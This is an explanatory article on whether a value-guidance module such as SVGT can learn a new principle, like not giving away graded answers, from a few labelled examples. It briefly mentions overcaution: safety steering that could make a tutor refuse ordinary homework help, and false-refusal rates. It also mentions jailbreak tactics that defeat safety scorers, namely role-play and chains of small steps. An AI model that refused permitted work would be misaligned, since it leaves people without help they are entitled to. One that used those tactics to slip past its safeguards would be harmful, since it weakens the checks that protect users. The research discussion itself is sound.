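# Few-shot adaptation of language model value alignment to new normative principles

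## Why a model's values may need to change, and what a few examples would have to do

Few-shot value adaptation is a proposed way to give a language model a new standard of conduct from a few labelled examples. A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. Training on a large body of text makes the model fluent, but fluency doesn't determine how it should respond to a request for a bomb recipe, or to a pupil who wants an essay to hand in. Aligning a model with values means changing the model, or the system around it, so that its responses meet standards that people have chosen.

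The most common method of aligning language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the second model rates highly. Because the human judgments are collected at one time, the finished model reflects what *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls a static snapshot of preferences. If opinion, law or the model's intended use changes later, developers have to collect new judgments and train the model again.

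Training of this kind changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the values end up mixed in with everything else the weights encode. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the values separate. Its system, the Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT), leaves the weights of the main language model, or backbone, unchanged and adds a value-guidance module, a separate trained component that evaluates the backbone's output against values and steers it. The module takes in the backbone's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a piece of text at a given layer of the model, and converts it into a point in its own smaller value space. A part of the module called the scorer then turns that point into a single number. Chen and colleagues trained the scorer on texts labelled "harmful" or "harmless", so the number measures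 risk of harm.

Their paper ends with a sentence on future research that proposes, among other things, to "explore few-shot adaptation to learn new normative principles". They offer no method or experiment for this, and there appears to be no published test on a module of this type. A normative principle is a standard for how the model ought to act. The module would learn the principle from a few labelled cases, called support examples. Papers differ on how many examples count as few-shot; here the term covers one to about a hundred.

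### How standards change

In a recent example from English schools, the Department for Education revised its expectations for classroom AI products a year after publishing them. The original January 2025 text of *Generative AI* (2025) included the expectation that products reliably keep users from harmful and inappropriate content. Its publication page lists new standards on cognitive development among the changes, and govdiff (2026), which tracks edits to government pages, preserves an official note that cites legal changes to the Online Safety Act.

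Under the revised *Generative AI* standards, a product for learners should not give final answers or full solutions by default. It should start with hints or partial steps, ask the learner to try something, and show a complete solution only after a genuine attempt. Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) links this to a "schools mode" that pupils had raised. A module that screened for harmful content throughout 2025 would not have scored any of these behaviors.

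Standards also differ between services that run at the same time. A nurse who asks a medical assistant for the maximum daily dose of a drug needs the figure at once, while a pupil who asks a tutor for the value of *x* may be better off without it. Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTutors*, argue that the main danger in tutoring is the quiet erosion of learning, which a check for toxic content would miss. They tested eleven models on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions and found what they class as pedagogical harm in an average of 17.7% of single exchanges and 77.8% of longer conversations. Within one family of models, increasing the size from 7 billion to 72 billion weights reduced some kinds of harm and increased others.

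Hazra and colleagues wrote the questions to tempt a tutor into bad teaching and raised the pressure from turn to turn, so these percentages do not describe an ordinary homework session. Ten of the eleven models tested were also open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. Still, the failures are specific to tutoring, and using a larger general-purpose model did not reliably fix them.

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally why standards change. It describes values as motivating people from within, and norms as mutual expectations that organisations usually set out in laws, guidelines or contracts. New technology, economic shifts and regulation change the norms, and a group's mix of values changes as members join and leave. A norm can also outlast its purpose, such as a vaccination requirement that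 remains after the pandemic ends.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of the harm that fixed alignment could do. It simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Three points in a 60-dimensional space describe each pair: the person's values, the assistant's record of those values, and the values that would serve the person best under current conditions. The last, which they call the environment, drifts over time and sometimes jumps. Experience pulls the person's values towards the environment with strength *w*. The assistant pulls them back towards its record with strength *α* and updates the record at rate *λ*. The full simulation adds the influence of friends and some random exploration.

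Without those additions, and with an environment that moves at a constant speed *v*, the person ends up trailing it by a fixed distance:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}\; v$$

At the paper's default settings (*α* and *λ* both 0.1, *w* 0.05) and a speed of 0.002 per step, the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 if the assistant exerted no pull. A stronger pull always increases the lag, and a faster update reduces it. After a sudden jump, a strong pull from an outdated record can keep people near their old values for a long time, a risk that Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in. In an extension of the model, giving every assistant the same developer-written values also makes distinct communities more alike. The researchers conclude that alignment should adapt over time, and they sketch a rule that weakens the assistant's pull while the person is catching up.

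The result depends on the assumption, acknowledged in the paper, that the environment always moves in the right direction. The model does not distinguish a healthy change of norms from the erosion of human rights protections, and in the second case an assistant that resists change might do some good. The result also concerns assistants that follow a user's past preferences rather than services that apply a written principle. It therefore supports having some way to change a system's values, but not changing them casually, and it does not show how many examples the change would take.

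Changing a model's values is slow in practice. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which presents a method for training models directly on written safety policies, describes the usual difficulty. Developers must first turn each new policy into training data. They can then train on the new data alone and risk erasing what the model learned before, or retrain on everything, which is too expensive. A small module that learned from a few examples would avoid most of the expense, but it might also lose what it had learned earlier.

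### Three kinds of adaptation

"Learning new values" can mean several different things, and success at one is no guarantee of success at another.

The mildest change is extending a known principle to a new kind of case. Suppose a module already steers a backbone away from helping with fraud, and criminals start using voice cloning. The principle stays the same, so a few labelled examples would show the scorer how to classify the new cases. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this when they checked how well their module applied an old principle to unfamiliar data, without any new examples. They ran it on ToxicChat, a set of real-world conversations not used in its training. It could still separate harmful from harmless text, though less well than on familiar data.

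Reweighting known values changes how much each value counts. Take a module that has one score for candour, *c*, and another for gentleness, *g*, and that ranks responses by the sum

$$a\,c + b\,g$$

A service for bereaved families may want a larger *b* than a service for auditors. Both scores already exist and the ranking depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*, so the support examples have to determine only that ratio, and sixteen could well be enough. Ajmeri and colleagues make a similar distinction between people and institutions: a person who reflects may reorder existing preferences or change their strength, whereas an organisation that revises its norms may create a new one. SVGT's module has only one score, for safety in general, so there is nothing to reweight until someone adds another.

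Learning a new principle means building a score for a distinction that the module has never represented. This is the hardest of the three, partly because the examples must show what the principle requires, when it applies, and when something more important overrides it. Several different rules will usually fit every label in a small set of examples.

More examples may not help either, if the value space doesn't capture the distinction. With the Llama-3.2-3B backbone, SVGT's module compresses hidden states of 3,072 numbers into a value space of 256, and its training favoured information that helped to tell harmful text from harmless. If a good response and a bad one map to the same point in that space, any scorer that uses only the value space will give them the same score, whether it has sixteen labels to learn from or a thousand. Separating them would require retraining the part of the module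 that builds the value space, or using the hidden states instead.

The situation may be better than that, because a principle that is new to the module need not be new to the backbone, whose training text probably included a good deal about teaching. The hidden state may therefore represent the distinction even if the value space doesn't, and some trace of it may have survived the compression by accident. This has to be measured for each module and principle.

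A related difficulty arises with written safety policies. *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark that tests models in several languages against specified policy definitions, distinguishes incremental updates within an existing set of regulations from evaluation under an entirely new one. It offers a way to handle updates but describes working out the intent of an unfamiliar system without prior exposure as an open problem. The parallel is loose, since BabelSafe uses explicit rules and a few-shot module would have only labelled cases, but having less information is unlikely to make the problem easier.

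### A tutor with sixteen examples

A tutoring service might run a module like SVGT's beside a frozen backbone and adopt the principle "on graded work, give the next step, not the finished answer". Its teachers would label 16 responses by whether they follow it. This principle is simpler than the English standard, which also covers ungraded work and allows a full solution after a real attempt.

An example from Hazra and colleagues shows what the labels have to capture. A pupil solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 asks whether *x* = 2. A good tutor suggests substituting 2 into the equation and checking. A bad one replies that *x* = 5 and writes out the whole derivation, which is correct and clear but leaves the pupil with nothing to work out.

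A scorer trained only on harmfulness may well rate the hint and the derivation as equally safe. This is an inference from its training labels, which concern things like toxicity and dangerous instructions that neither reply contains. If it is right, both replies already score about as well as a reply can, so the module has no basis for steering towards the hint.

The condition "on graded work" makes the task even harder, because the same derivation might be welcome to a pupil revising from last year's paper. Each label therefore applies to a response in a particular setting, and the module has to infer from the conversation whether the work counts towards a mark. If all 16 examples come from graded assignments, they contain no information about where the principle stops applying.

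The adaptation's success depends on conformance, which is how well responses follow the new principle on cases outside the 16, including other subjects, other phrasings and pupils who keep asking. A tutor that offers a hint in its first reply and the full answer in its fifth has not conformed. The gap that Hazra and colleagues found between single exchanges and long conversations suggests that this failure will be common.

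The system must also keep following the principles it learned earlier, which is called retention. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a paper on the continual training of language models, covers both demands in one training objective that combines a term for current preferences with a weighted term that keeps the model close to its earlier aligned behaviour. The weight matters because either demand is easy to meet alone. A module that learns nothing has perfect retention, and a tutor can avoid ever giving away a finished answer by replying to every message with "what have you tried so far?"

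The new principle and the old one can also conflict in a single request. Suppose a pupil asks how to make a poisonous gas at home and says the question comes from a graded chemistry assignment. The new principle alone favours giving the next step, but the old one requires a refusal. A module that had overfit its 16 examples could steer the backbone into supplying the first stage of the synthesis.

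## How a value-guidance module works, and which parts are tied to its first principles

Whether SVGT's module could learn the tutoring principle from 16 examples depends on which of its parts would have to change. Besides the scorer, the module has an encoder, which maps hidden states into the value space, and a generator, which produces bridge tokens. These tokens are vectors inserted after the prompt to influence the text the backbone writes. Chen and colleagues trained every part on safety data, but a new scorer would be much easier to supply than a new generator.

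### From hidden states to a score

The backbone first processes the text as usual, up to a layer past its middle: layer 7 of 12 in GPT-2, layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, and layer 22 of 32 in Mistral-7B. The module takes the hidden states at that layer, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Chen and colleagues chose the depth by testing the module at several layers of GPT-2. It told harmful text from harmless text most accurately at layers between about 50% and 80% of the way through.

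The encoder takes one vector for the whole text. With the two smaller backbones, the module uses the hidden state of the last token. With the two larger ones, it uses attention pooling, which averages the hidden states of all the tokens using weights learned in training. Attention pooling raised Llama-3.2-3B's AUROC from 0.837 to 0.870 in a short training run. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

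The encoder has two pathways because the same words can be harmless after one prompt and dangerous after another. "Mix the two in a sealed container" might be about salad dressing or about cleaning chemicals. One pathway, *f*<sub>u</sub>, processes the response alone. The other, *f*<sub>c</sub>, processes the response together with the prompt:

$$u = f_u(h_r), \qquad c = \mathrm{CrossAttn}\big(f_c(h_r),\, f_c(h_p)\big), \qquad z = \mathcal{R}(u + \gamma\, c)$$

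Here *h*<sub>r</sub> and *h*<sub>p</sub> represent the response and the prompt, and cross-attention brings information from the prompt into the representation of the response. The number *γ* sets how much weight the context gets, and *R* is another small network that refines the sum. The result, *z*, is the point in the value space, made up of 128 numbers for the smaller backbones and 256 for the larger ones.

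Adding the prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's AUROC from 0.785 to 0.909 on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses with safety labels. On WildGuardMix, a similar collection, Llama's AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.939 and Mistral-7B's fell by about three points. Chen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training the second pathway disturbed the shared network *R*, which already worked well on that dataset. Still, the drop is a small measured case of a module losing some of its existing performance while it learns something new.

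The scorer is a single linear layer, which multiplies each number in *z* by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

$$D(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

In the paper's main text, a high score means alignment with values, but in its appendix, a high score means risk. The formulas below follow the appendix, so a higher score means more risk, and zero is the boundary between harmless and harmful.

### From the score to the text

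When the score is above zero, the module computes a correction, a step in the value space that would reduce the risk. It uses the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and steps the opposite way. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the correction is

$$\Delta z = -\eta\,\frac{s}{\lVert \nabla_z s\rVert}\cdot\frac{\nabla_z s}{\lVert \nabla_z s\rVert}, \qquad s = \max\big(0,\, D(z)\big)$$

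The setting *η* controls the step size and defaults to 1. If the score is zero or below, the correction is zero.

Because the scorer is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, namely the weights *w*. For a risky text the formula therefore reduces to

$$\Delta z = -\eta\,\frac{D(z)}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\; w$$

With *η* at 1, this is the shortest step that brings the score down to exactly zero. For example, a text with a score of 2, under a weight vector of length 4, would get a step of length 0.5. Chen and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their formula and choice of scorer. The correction always points the same way, and only its length depends on the text. The fixed direction will matter for any attempt to add a second principle to the module.

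The module passes the correction to the generator rather than adding it to the backbone's hidden states. The generator uses the correction, along with a hidden state from the text so far, to produce bridge tokens. Each bridge token is the sum of a learned base vector, a vector for its position among the bridge tokens, and an adjustment that depends on the current value signal. The settings table lists five bridge tokens for the smaller backbones and seven for the larger ones, although some experiments on Llama-3.2-3B used ten.

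The bridge tokens sit between the prompt and the response. In the layers above the one where the module takes its input, the backbone can draw on them while it writes, much as it draws on the words of the prompt. Every five tokens the module scores the text again and updates them:

$$B = 0.8\,B_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,B_{\text{new}}$$

The old bridge tokens still make up about half of the mixture after three updates, or 15 tokens of text, since 0.8³ is about 0.51. When Chen and colleagues varied the share of the old tokens kept at each update, shares of 0.6 to 0.8 gave the safest output. Never updating the bridge tokens left the module unable to respond as the text changed, and replacing them completely each time made the guidance erratic.

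They also tried the more obvious design, which converts the correction back to the size of a hidden state and adds it directly to the backbone. On Llama-3.2-3B and WildGuardMix, the average harmful score was 13.3 with this design and 7.8 with bridge tokens. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 6.7 without guidance, 7.3 with bridge tokens, and 10.3 with direct addition.

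### What the module learned from

Training takes place in three stages, and the backbone stays frozen throughout.

The first stage trains the response-only pathway and the scorer on about 90,000 samples, with 30,000 each from WildGuardMix, Jigsaw (online comments labelled for toxicity), and ToxiGen (a dataset for detecting harmful generated text). The module scores each text, and training adjusts its weights to bring the score closer to the text's label, "harmful" or "harmless".

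The second stage adds the pathway that includes the prompt. This stage uses 60,000 prompt-response pairs, half from WildGuardMix and half from BeaverTails. The new pathway's learning rate is fifty times that of the old one, so that the old one changes only slightly.

In the third stage, Chen and colleagues freeze the encoder and the scorer and train the generator alone, on 60,000 prompts from the same two collections with safe responses. The training objective has three terms:

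$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + 2.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term falls as the backbone, with the bridge tokens in place, assigns more probability to the safe response. The second penalises the risk that the frozen scorer measures at every position in the response. The third keeps the bridge tokens close in scale to the prompt's hidden states. So the generator learns what safe replies in these datasets look like and learns to lower this particular scorer's risk scores.

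### How well it works for safety

Chen and colleagues compared SVGT with four other ways of making the same backbones safer. The simplest was a system prompt, a short instruction to be harmless and refuse dangerous requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of safe and harmful responses, here through a small set of added weights. Inference-time intervention (ITI) adds fixed steering directions inside the model while it writes. RE-Control trains a separate value model and repeatedly adjusts the backbone's hidden states to raise the score the value model gives them.

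The main test used HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. For each of 200 harmful behaviours, an automated attack generated five prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The table shows the percentage of these 1,000 prompts that led to harmful text, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

| Backbone | No guidance | System prompt | DPO | ITI | RE-Control | SVGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
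| GPT-2 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 25.0 | 44.1 | 40.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 70.3 | 41.2 | 29.4 | 46.8 | 36.3 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.0 | 37.0 | 25.5 | 28.7 | 30.5 | 18.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.2 | 38.8 | 35.5 | 34.4 | 28.7 | 17.2 |

SVGT had the lowest rate on every backbone. Part of its lead over the system prompt reflects the choice of models, because GPT-2 was never trained to follow instructions and barely responded to the prompt. All four backbones are small, at 7 billion weights or fewer, so the results do not show how the module would compare with a carefully written prompt on a large commercial model.

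According to the paper's abstract, SVGT generally reduces harmful scores by over 70%. This holds on WildGuardMix, where scores fell by 72% to 89%, and HarmBench attack success fell by 72% to 80%. On BeaverTails, harmful scores fell by 74% for Mistral-7B but only 45% to 53% for the other three backbones.

The harmful scores on WildGuardMix and BeaverTails come from SVGT's own scorer, which the generator was trained to score well on. HarmBench is better evidence because its classifier was not used in training. Chen and colleagues also tested 100 HarmBench prompts with four automated judges, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judges put attack success at 63–67% without guidance and 19–21% with it, so the improvement does not depend on one classifier.

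The refusal rates are less reliable. They exceed 75% on every backbone, but they were measured by searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot". In one of the paper's GPT-2 examples, a reply that begins "I cannot recommend it enough" counts as a refusal.

A comparison with prefix tuning gives more evidence of what the value score contributes. Prefix tuning also gives the backbone learned vectors, but they are the same for every prompt and do not depend on a value score. With ten vectors and the same safety loss, prefix tuning cut attack success on Llama-3.2-3B from 67.0% to 31.5%, while SVGT cut it to 18.5%. Prefix tuning therefore achieved about three quarters of SVGT's improvement without scoring the text during generation.

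This is awkward for few-shot adaptation, which is meant to change the behaviour by changing the score. The remaining 13 points might come from the score, the regular updates, or the hidden state that the generator also receives. None of the reported ablations gives the generator a blank or shuffled correction, which would help separate these explanations.

However, the guidance appears fairly selective. On 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, false refusals rose from 14.8% to 16.4%, or about four more prompts. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 55% to 53% on a general knowledge test and from 64% to 61% on school mathematics. Generation took 52% to 65% longer, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation for large services.

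For the ToxicChat test, they also trained two simpler classifiers on the second-stage data. One was a linear probe applied directly to the backbone's hidden states, and the other was a small neural network with about as many weights as the encoder. They compared all three on 1,000 familiar samples and 1,000 from ToxicChat.

| Classifier | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | 0.880 | 0.554 |
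| Small neural network | 0.906 | 0.575 |
| SVGT encoder and scorer | 0.963 | 0.794 |

The simpler classifiers fell almost to chance, while SVGT's module kept much of its ability. Chen and colleagues credit the two-pathway design. The extra training data may also have helped, if the encoder kept what it had learned in the first stage from tens of thousands of labelled texts that the other two classifiers were not trained on. Either way, the module was trained on a lot of labelled safety data, and there is no reason to expect the same robustness for a principle learned from 16 examples.

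The guidance also worked on unfamiliar prompts, cutting attack success from 67% to 23% on 100 prompts from ToxicChat. But Chen and colleagues report that the scorer still fails in roughly 10% of cases, particularly when role-play or a chain of smaller steps hides the harmful intent. A wrong score can push the text in the wrong direction. Pupils who want an answer may well find similar tactics, such as asking a tutor for one small step after another.

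### What a new principle would require

When the tutor in the earlier example writes out the whole derivation of *x* = 5, the existing scorer would probably give the reply a score below zero. The correction would then be zero, and the module would do little to change the reply.

The smallest change is to add a second scorer, with its own weights *w*′ and constant *b*′, that gives a positive score when a reply gives away the answer to graded work. In a 256-dimensional value space, this means finding 257 numbers and leaving everything else unchanged. The old scorer would remain in place for safety. A few examples might be enough to find usable numbers, but only if hints and full solutions already occupy different parts of the value space.

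The encoder may not distinguish a hint from a solution, because it learned only to separate harmful text from harmless text. Its robustness on ToxicChat may even be a bad sign. An encoder can work across datasets by discarding whatever varies between them but has no bearing on harm, and that could easily include the difference between a hint and a solution.

Some of the loss could happen before the encoder's two pathways begin. The pooling weights, which were learned from safety labels, determine which tokens contribute most to the vector that represents the text. A reply may break the tutoring principle through a single token, the "5" in "*x* = 5", and the pooling might give that token almost no weight. The layer was also chosen using a safety test, although a layer that works well for detecting harm could also work well for other judgments about meaning.

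The condition "on graded work" creates a separate problem because the evidence for it is usually in the prompt. SVGT has a pathway for the prompt, which is an advantage over a module that scores only responses. But that pathway learned to detect what in a prompt makes a response harmful. Whether an exercise is graded has nothing to do with harm, so the pathway may not carry that information.

If the value space lacks the distinction, developers could retrain the encoder. This would move the points that the old scorer relies on, so its weights might no longer fit. The slip on WildGuardMix suggests this can happen even when the new training data are also about safety. Adding a second encoder and leaving the first unchanged would protect the old principle, but developers would have to train the new encoder on very few examples, when the original needed about 150,000 samples over two stages.

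Another option is to fit the new scorer directly to the backbone's hidden states, bypassing the value space. This is essentially the linear probe whose AUROC dropped to 0.554 on ToxicChat, even though it was trained on far more than 16 examples. A probe for tutoring might do better, since some distinctions are easier to find in the hidden states than others, but its performance on familiar exercises would not reliably predict its performance on new ones.

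Both options assume that the backbone represents the distinction. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), a later paper on steering specialised models, notes that methods which take steering directions from a model's own activations assume that the model still encodes safety reliably. Its method, CREST, matches the model's internal representations to those of a second, aligned model, then uses guidance from that second model. A tutoring service could in principle do the same if it had access to a model that already tutors well.

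**The generator.** Suppose the new scorer works perfectly and gives the full derivation a high score. The module then passes the generator a correction along *w*′, but the generator was trained only with corrections along the fixed safety direction *w*. The part of *w*′ that overlaps with *w* would act as a safety correction. The rest of *w*′ points in directions that never occurred in training, so its effect on the text is unknown.

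In the paper's pseudocode for the third stage, the generator receives the gradient unscaled by the score. For a linear scorer, that gradient is the same vector for every training example. If the actual code works this way, the correction never varied during training, so the generator could not have learned to respond to differences in it. Any sensitivity to context must then come from the hidden state it also receives.

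The generator mostly learned to produce refusals. Chen and colleagues examined how bridge tokens changed Llama-3.2-3B's word probabilities after the prompt "How to make a bomb". At the first step, the probability of "I" rose by 0.457 and the probability of ending the reply at once rose by 0.150. By the twentieth step, "dangerous" was among the words whose probability rose most. These changes suit a refusal to help make a bomb, but a pupil stuck on an equation needs a question or a hint. Raising the probability of the same words in a tutoring session could make the tutor refuse to help with homework, which would prevent it from giving away answers but also from teaching.

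A new principle would therefore probably require retraining the generator, or a generator prepared in advance to accept many different directions. Retraining is not a few-shot task if it resembles the original training. The training loss settled within about 2,500 steps at two to four examples per step, which suggests that 5,000 to 10,000 examples might give most of the benefit of the full 60,000. Even 5,000 is more than 300 times the number the teachers have labelled. Those examples would also have to be good replies to pupils, whereas the scorer needs only labels. If the developers trained the generator on tutoring alone, it could lose its ability to steer away from harm.

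Chen and colleagues argue that because the module is separate, developers could swap in modules for different cultures or individual preferences, or combine several, without retraining the backbone. The design does allow this, since the backbone's weights would not need to change. But someone would first have to train each replacement module, and SVGT's training used about 210,000 samples across its three stages. All of the paper's experiments concern a single general notion of safety. None replaces one value module with another, and the paper leaves the behaviour of several competing modules to future research.

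As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of the original results either. The nearest later work on learning norms from examples, *Reading the Room* (2026), uses a very different kind of module. Its "normative modules" prompt a language model to edit a newcomer's response to fit a group's norms. One version gives the model transcripts of members who follow the norm and asks it to rewrite the response to match. Another asks the model to first infer the criteria behind the transcripts and then apply them.

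Neither version has a scorer, value space or generator trained on an earlier principle, so a new norm requires only new transcripts. But both revise a draft after the model has written it, and both depend on the editing model to recognise the norm. SVGT's module can intervene every few tokens while the backbone is writing, but only for the principle its generator was trained on.

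## Choosing examples that pin down the principle

Even if a value space separated hints from finished answers, the labels would still have to show that this difference matters, rather than some other one. Suppose the teachers start by labeling eight replies to graded algebra homework. Four give a hint and end with a question, such as "What happens if you subtract 5 from both sides?" The other four write out the whole solution. The teachers mean "no finished answers on graded work", but the labels fit "no finished answers in maths" and "end with a question" equally well.

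These rules give different answers only in cases that the teachers left out. A tutor that follows the maths rule will write a pupil's graded history essay, but will withhold a worked solution from someone revising from last year's paper. Under the question rule, "So *x* = 5. Does that make sense?" counts as a good reply, even though it gives away the solution.

Nelson Goodman gave the general problem its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a similar doubt about rules that a person already follows. Someone who has only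 added numbers below 57 might have been following "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for such numbers and 5 for everything else. Their past answers don't settle whether they should answer 125 or 5 when asked to add 68 and 57.

People still learn rules, partly because they find green more natural than grue. Any learner needs such a preference before it sees an example. A value-guidance module gets its preferences from its design and earlier training, and its teachers can't assume that those preferences match their own.

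### How many accidental rules survive

A rough calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how quickly examples remove accidental rules. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant yes/no features describe each reply, such as whether it contains a fraction or mentions the pupil's name. Each is independent of the others and true of half of all replies. The chance that a given feature matches all *n* labels is 1 in 2ⁿ, and the chance that it exactly reverses them is the same. A scorer can use either kind, since it can give a feature a negative weight. The expected number of features that fit is therefore

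$$10{,}000 \times \frac{2}{2^{n}}$$

This comes to about 78 with 8 examples and about 0.3 with 16.

The count that makes sixteen examples look sufficient considers only one feature at a time. A rule may combine two, as in "contains a fraction and mentions the pupil's name". With eight good and eight bad replies, about 300 rules of the form "A and B" would still fit every label by chance, if either part may be negated. SVGT's scorer combines up to 256 numbers, so it can fit any labels for the 16 examples, even random ones, unless the points happen to lie in a special arrangement. A perfect fit is therefore very weak evidence that the scorer has found the principle.

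Real features aren't independent either. Finished answers tend to be longer than hints and to contain more equals signs. Length and equals signs will keep matching the labels if the teachers add more examples of the same sort.

Charlie Steiner encountered this problem in the Alignment Forum post *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* The post considers a system that first learns a predictive model of the world without labels. A classifier then learns from a few labelled examples which states of that world are good, and the system acts to bring about the states the classifier rates highly. Few-shot adaptation of a value-guidance module would similarly fit a score to an existing representation and steer by it.

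Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, explains why he gave up on this approach. The intended concept is only one of many hypotheses that fit the examples about equally well. A better starting preference among hypotheses would help. Steiner notes that gestures and broken Latin would be enough to get an ancient Roman to classify horses, because the Roman already has the concept, whereas potassium-40 would need a long explanation. But even with a good starting preference, "the things the humans would give as examples" remains a rival hypothesis. It predicts the labels better than the intended concept does, because it also predicts the humans' mistakes. In the tutoring case, it amounts to "whatever these teachers would approve", which differs from good teaching whenever a reply fools them.

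Steiner was trying to convey human values as a whole, and he came to doubt that the human always intends a single concept. A tutoring principle is much narrower, and teachers can say a lot about what they intend, so his doubt applies only partly here.

The forum discussion *Communicating concepts in value learning* describes a problem that more examples of the usual kind wouldn't solve. One commenter imagines showing a highly capable AI millions of acceptable and unacceptable burritos. A burrito containing a tiny self-replicating machine would still resemble the acceptable ones, because nobody had made one like it for either set. A tutor could create a similar problem by replying "Why not try *x* = 5?", which suggests a single step, ends with a question and contains no derivation, yet reveals the answer. The teachers may not think of such a reply until a steered backbone writes it, which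 is a reason to take some examples from the backbone's own output.

### The size principle

A learner can also draw conclusions from which examples it received. If every violation it sees comes from maths, it may suspect that the rule is about maths. The size principle makes this precise: among the rules that fit all the examples, give more weight to those that cover fewer cases. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, set out the formula. If *n* examples come independently and at random from the |*h*| cases that a rule *h* covers, their probability is

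$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

as long as the rule covers all of them, and zero otherwise. The learner multiplies this by the rule's prior probability, meaning how plausible it was beforehand.

*When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020) illustrates the idea with dice. Someone rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1 with a die that has either four sides or ten. Either die could produce these rolls, but the four-sided die is about 1,500 times more likely to.

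The same arithmetic can mislead a tutor. Suppose, again as an illustration, that "no finished answers on graded work" covers 60 cases and "no finished answers in maths" covers only 20 of them. Four violations drawn only from maths favour the narrow rule by

$$\frac{(1/20)^4}{(1/60)^4} = 3^4 = 81$$

to 1. A learner that began by thinking the broad rule ten times more plausible would still end up favouring the narrow one by about 8 to 1. Yet a single violation from history rules the narrow rule out completely. The fifth example therefore does far more good if it comes from another subject.

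The figure of 81 holds only if the examples were sampled at random. If the teachers chose maths because they happened to be marking it, the lack of history examples isn't evidence about the rule. A scorer trained in the ordinary way wouldn't make this calculation, because its training compares predicted labels with actual ones and doesn't account for how anyone chose the cases. Its behaviour on history replies would depend on where they fall in the value space. In either case, the remedy is to include history examples.

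There is fairly consistent evidence that people follow the size principle when they judge how similar two things are. The principle predicts that a shared feature, such as "has wings", counts for more when fewer things have it. Peterson and Griffiths estimated the weight people give to each feature and found that it correlated negatively with the number of things sharing the feature in nearly every dataset. The correlation averaged −0.43 across 15 categories of words and −0.63 across 17 further sets, but its strength varied widely, for reasons they could not identify.

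### How people infer a rule from a few violations

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) applied the size principle to morality in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. Many moral rules forbid doing something but not letting it happen. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) explains the argument using promises. A person's own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises. Children mostly hear about what they themselves should or shouldn't do, so the size principle favours the narrower reading, in which the rule covers only their own acts.

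In the experiments, participants saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) summarises the main result. When the samples described someone causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent an outcome. They extended the rule to omissions only when the samples included omissions. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that one sample violation was enough for participants to conclude that a rule concerned acts.

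A tutoring service could have the same gap. Its teachers might also want the tutor not to silently accept an answer that a pupil has plainly copied from a friend. If all the labelled violations show the tutor writing out answers, a person would probably not infer that the rule also covers accepting copied ones without comment, and there is little reason to expect a module to do so.

Ayars and Nichols also found that earlier rules affect how people read a new one. Participants who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a fourth, unfamiliar rule forbade allowing its outcome too. Three such rules had more effect than one. Ayars and Nichols call this expectation about rules in general an overhypothesis, a term from Goodman. A module previously trained only to avoid harm may also have learned biases that don't suit teaching, although nobody has measured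 this.

Partington and colleagues tested whether people consider the size of the group that a rule might cover. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 inhabitants, around 35% of whom wore a ribbon or, in a second round, a hat. A video marked four wearers, all from one group, as breaking a rule. That group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the population, depending on the condition. Participants judged whether wearers outside the sampled group were also breaking the rule.

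| Sampled group's share of the island | Odds for the narrow rule, with no prior bias | Participants who applied the rule outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |

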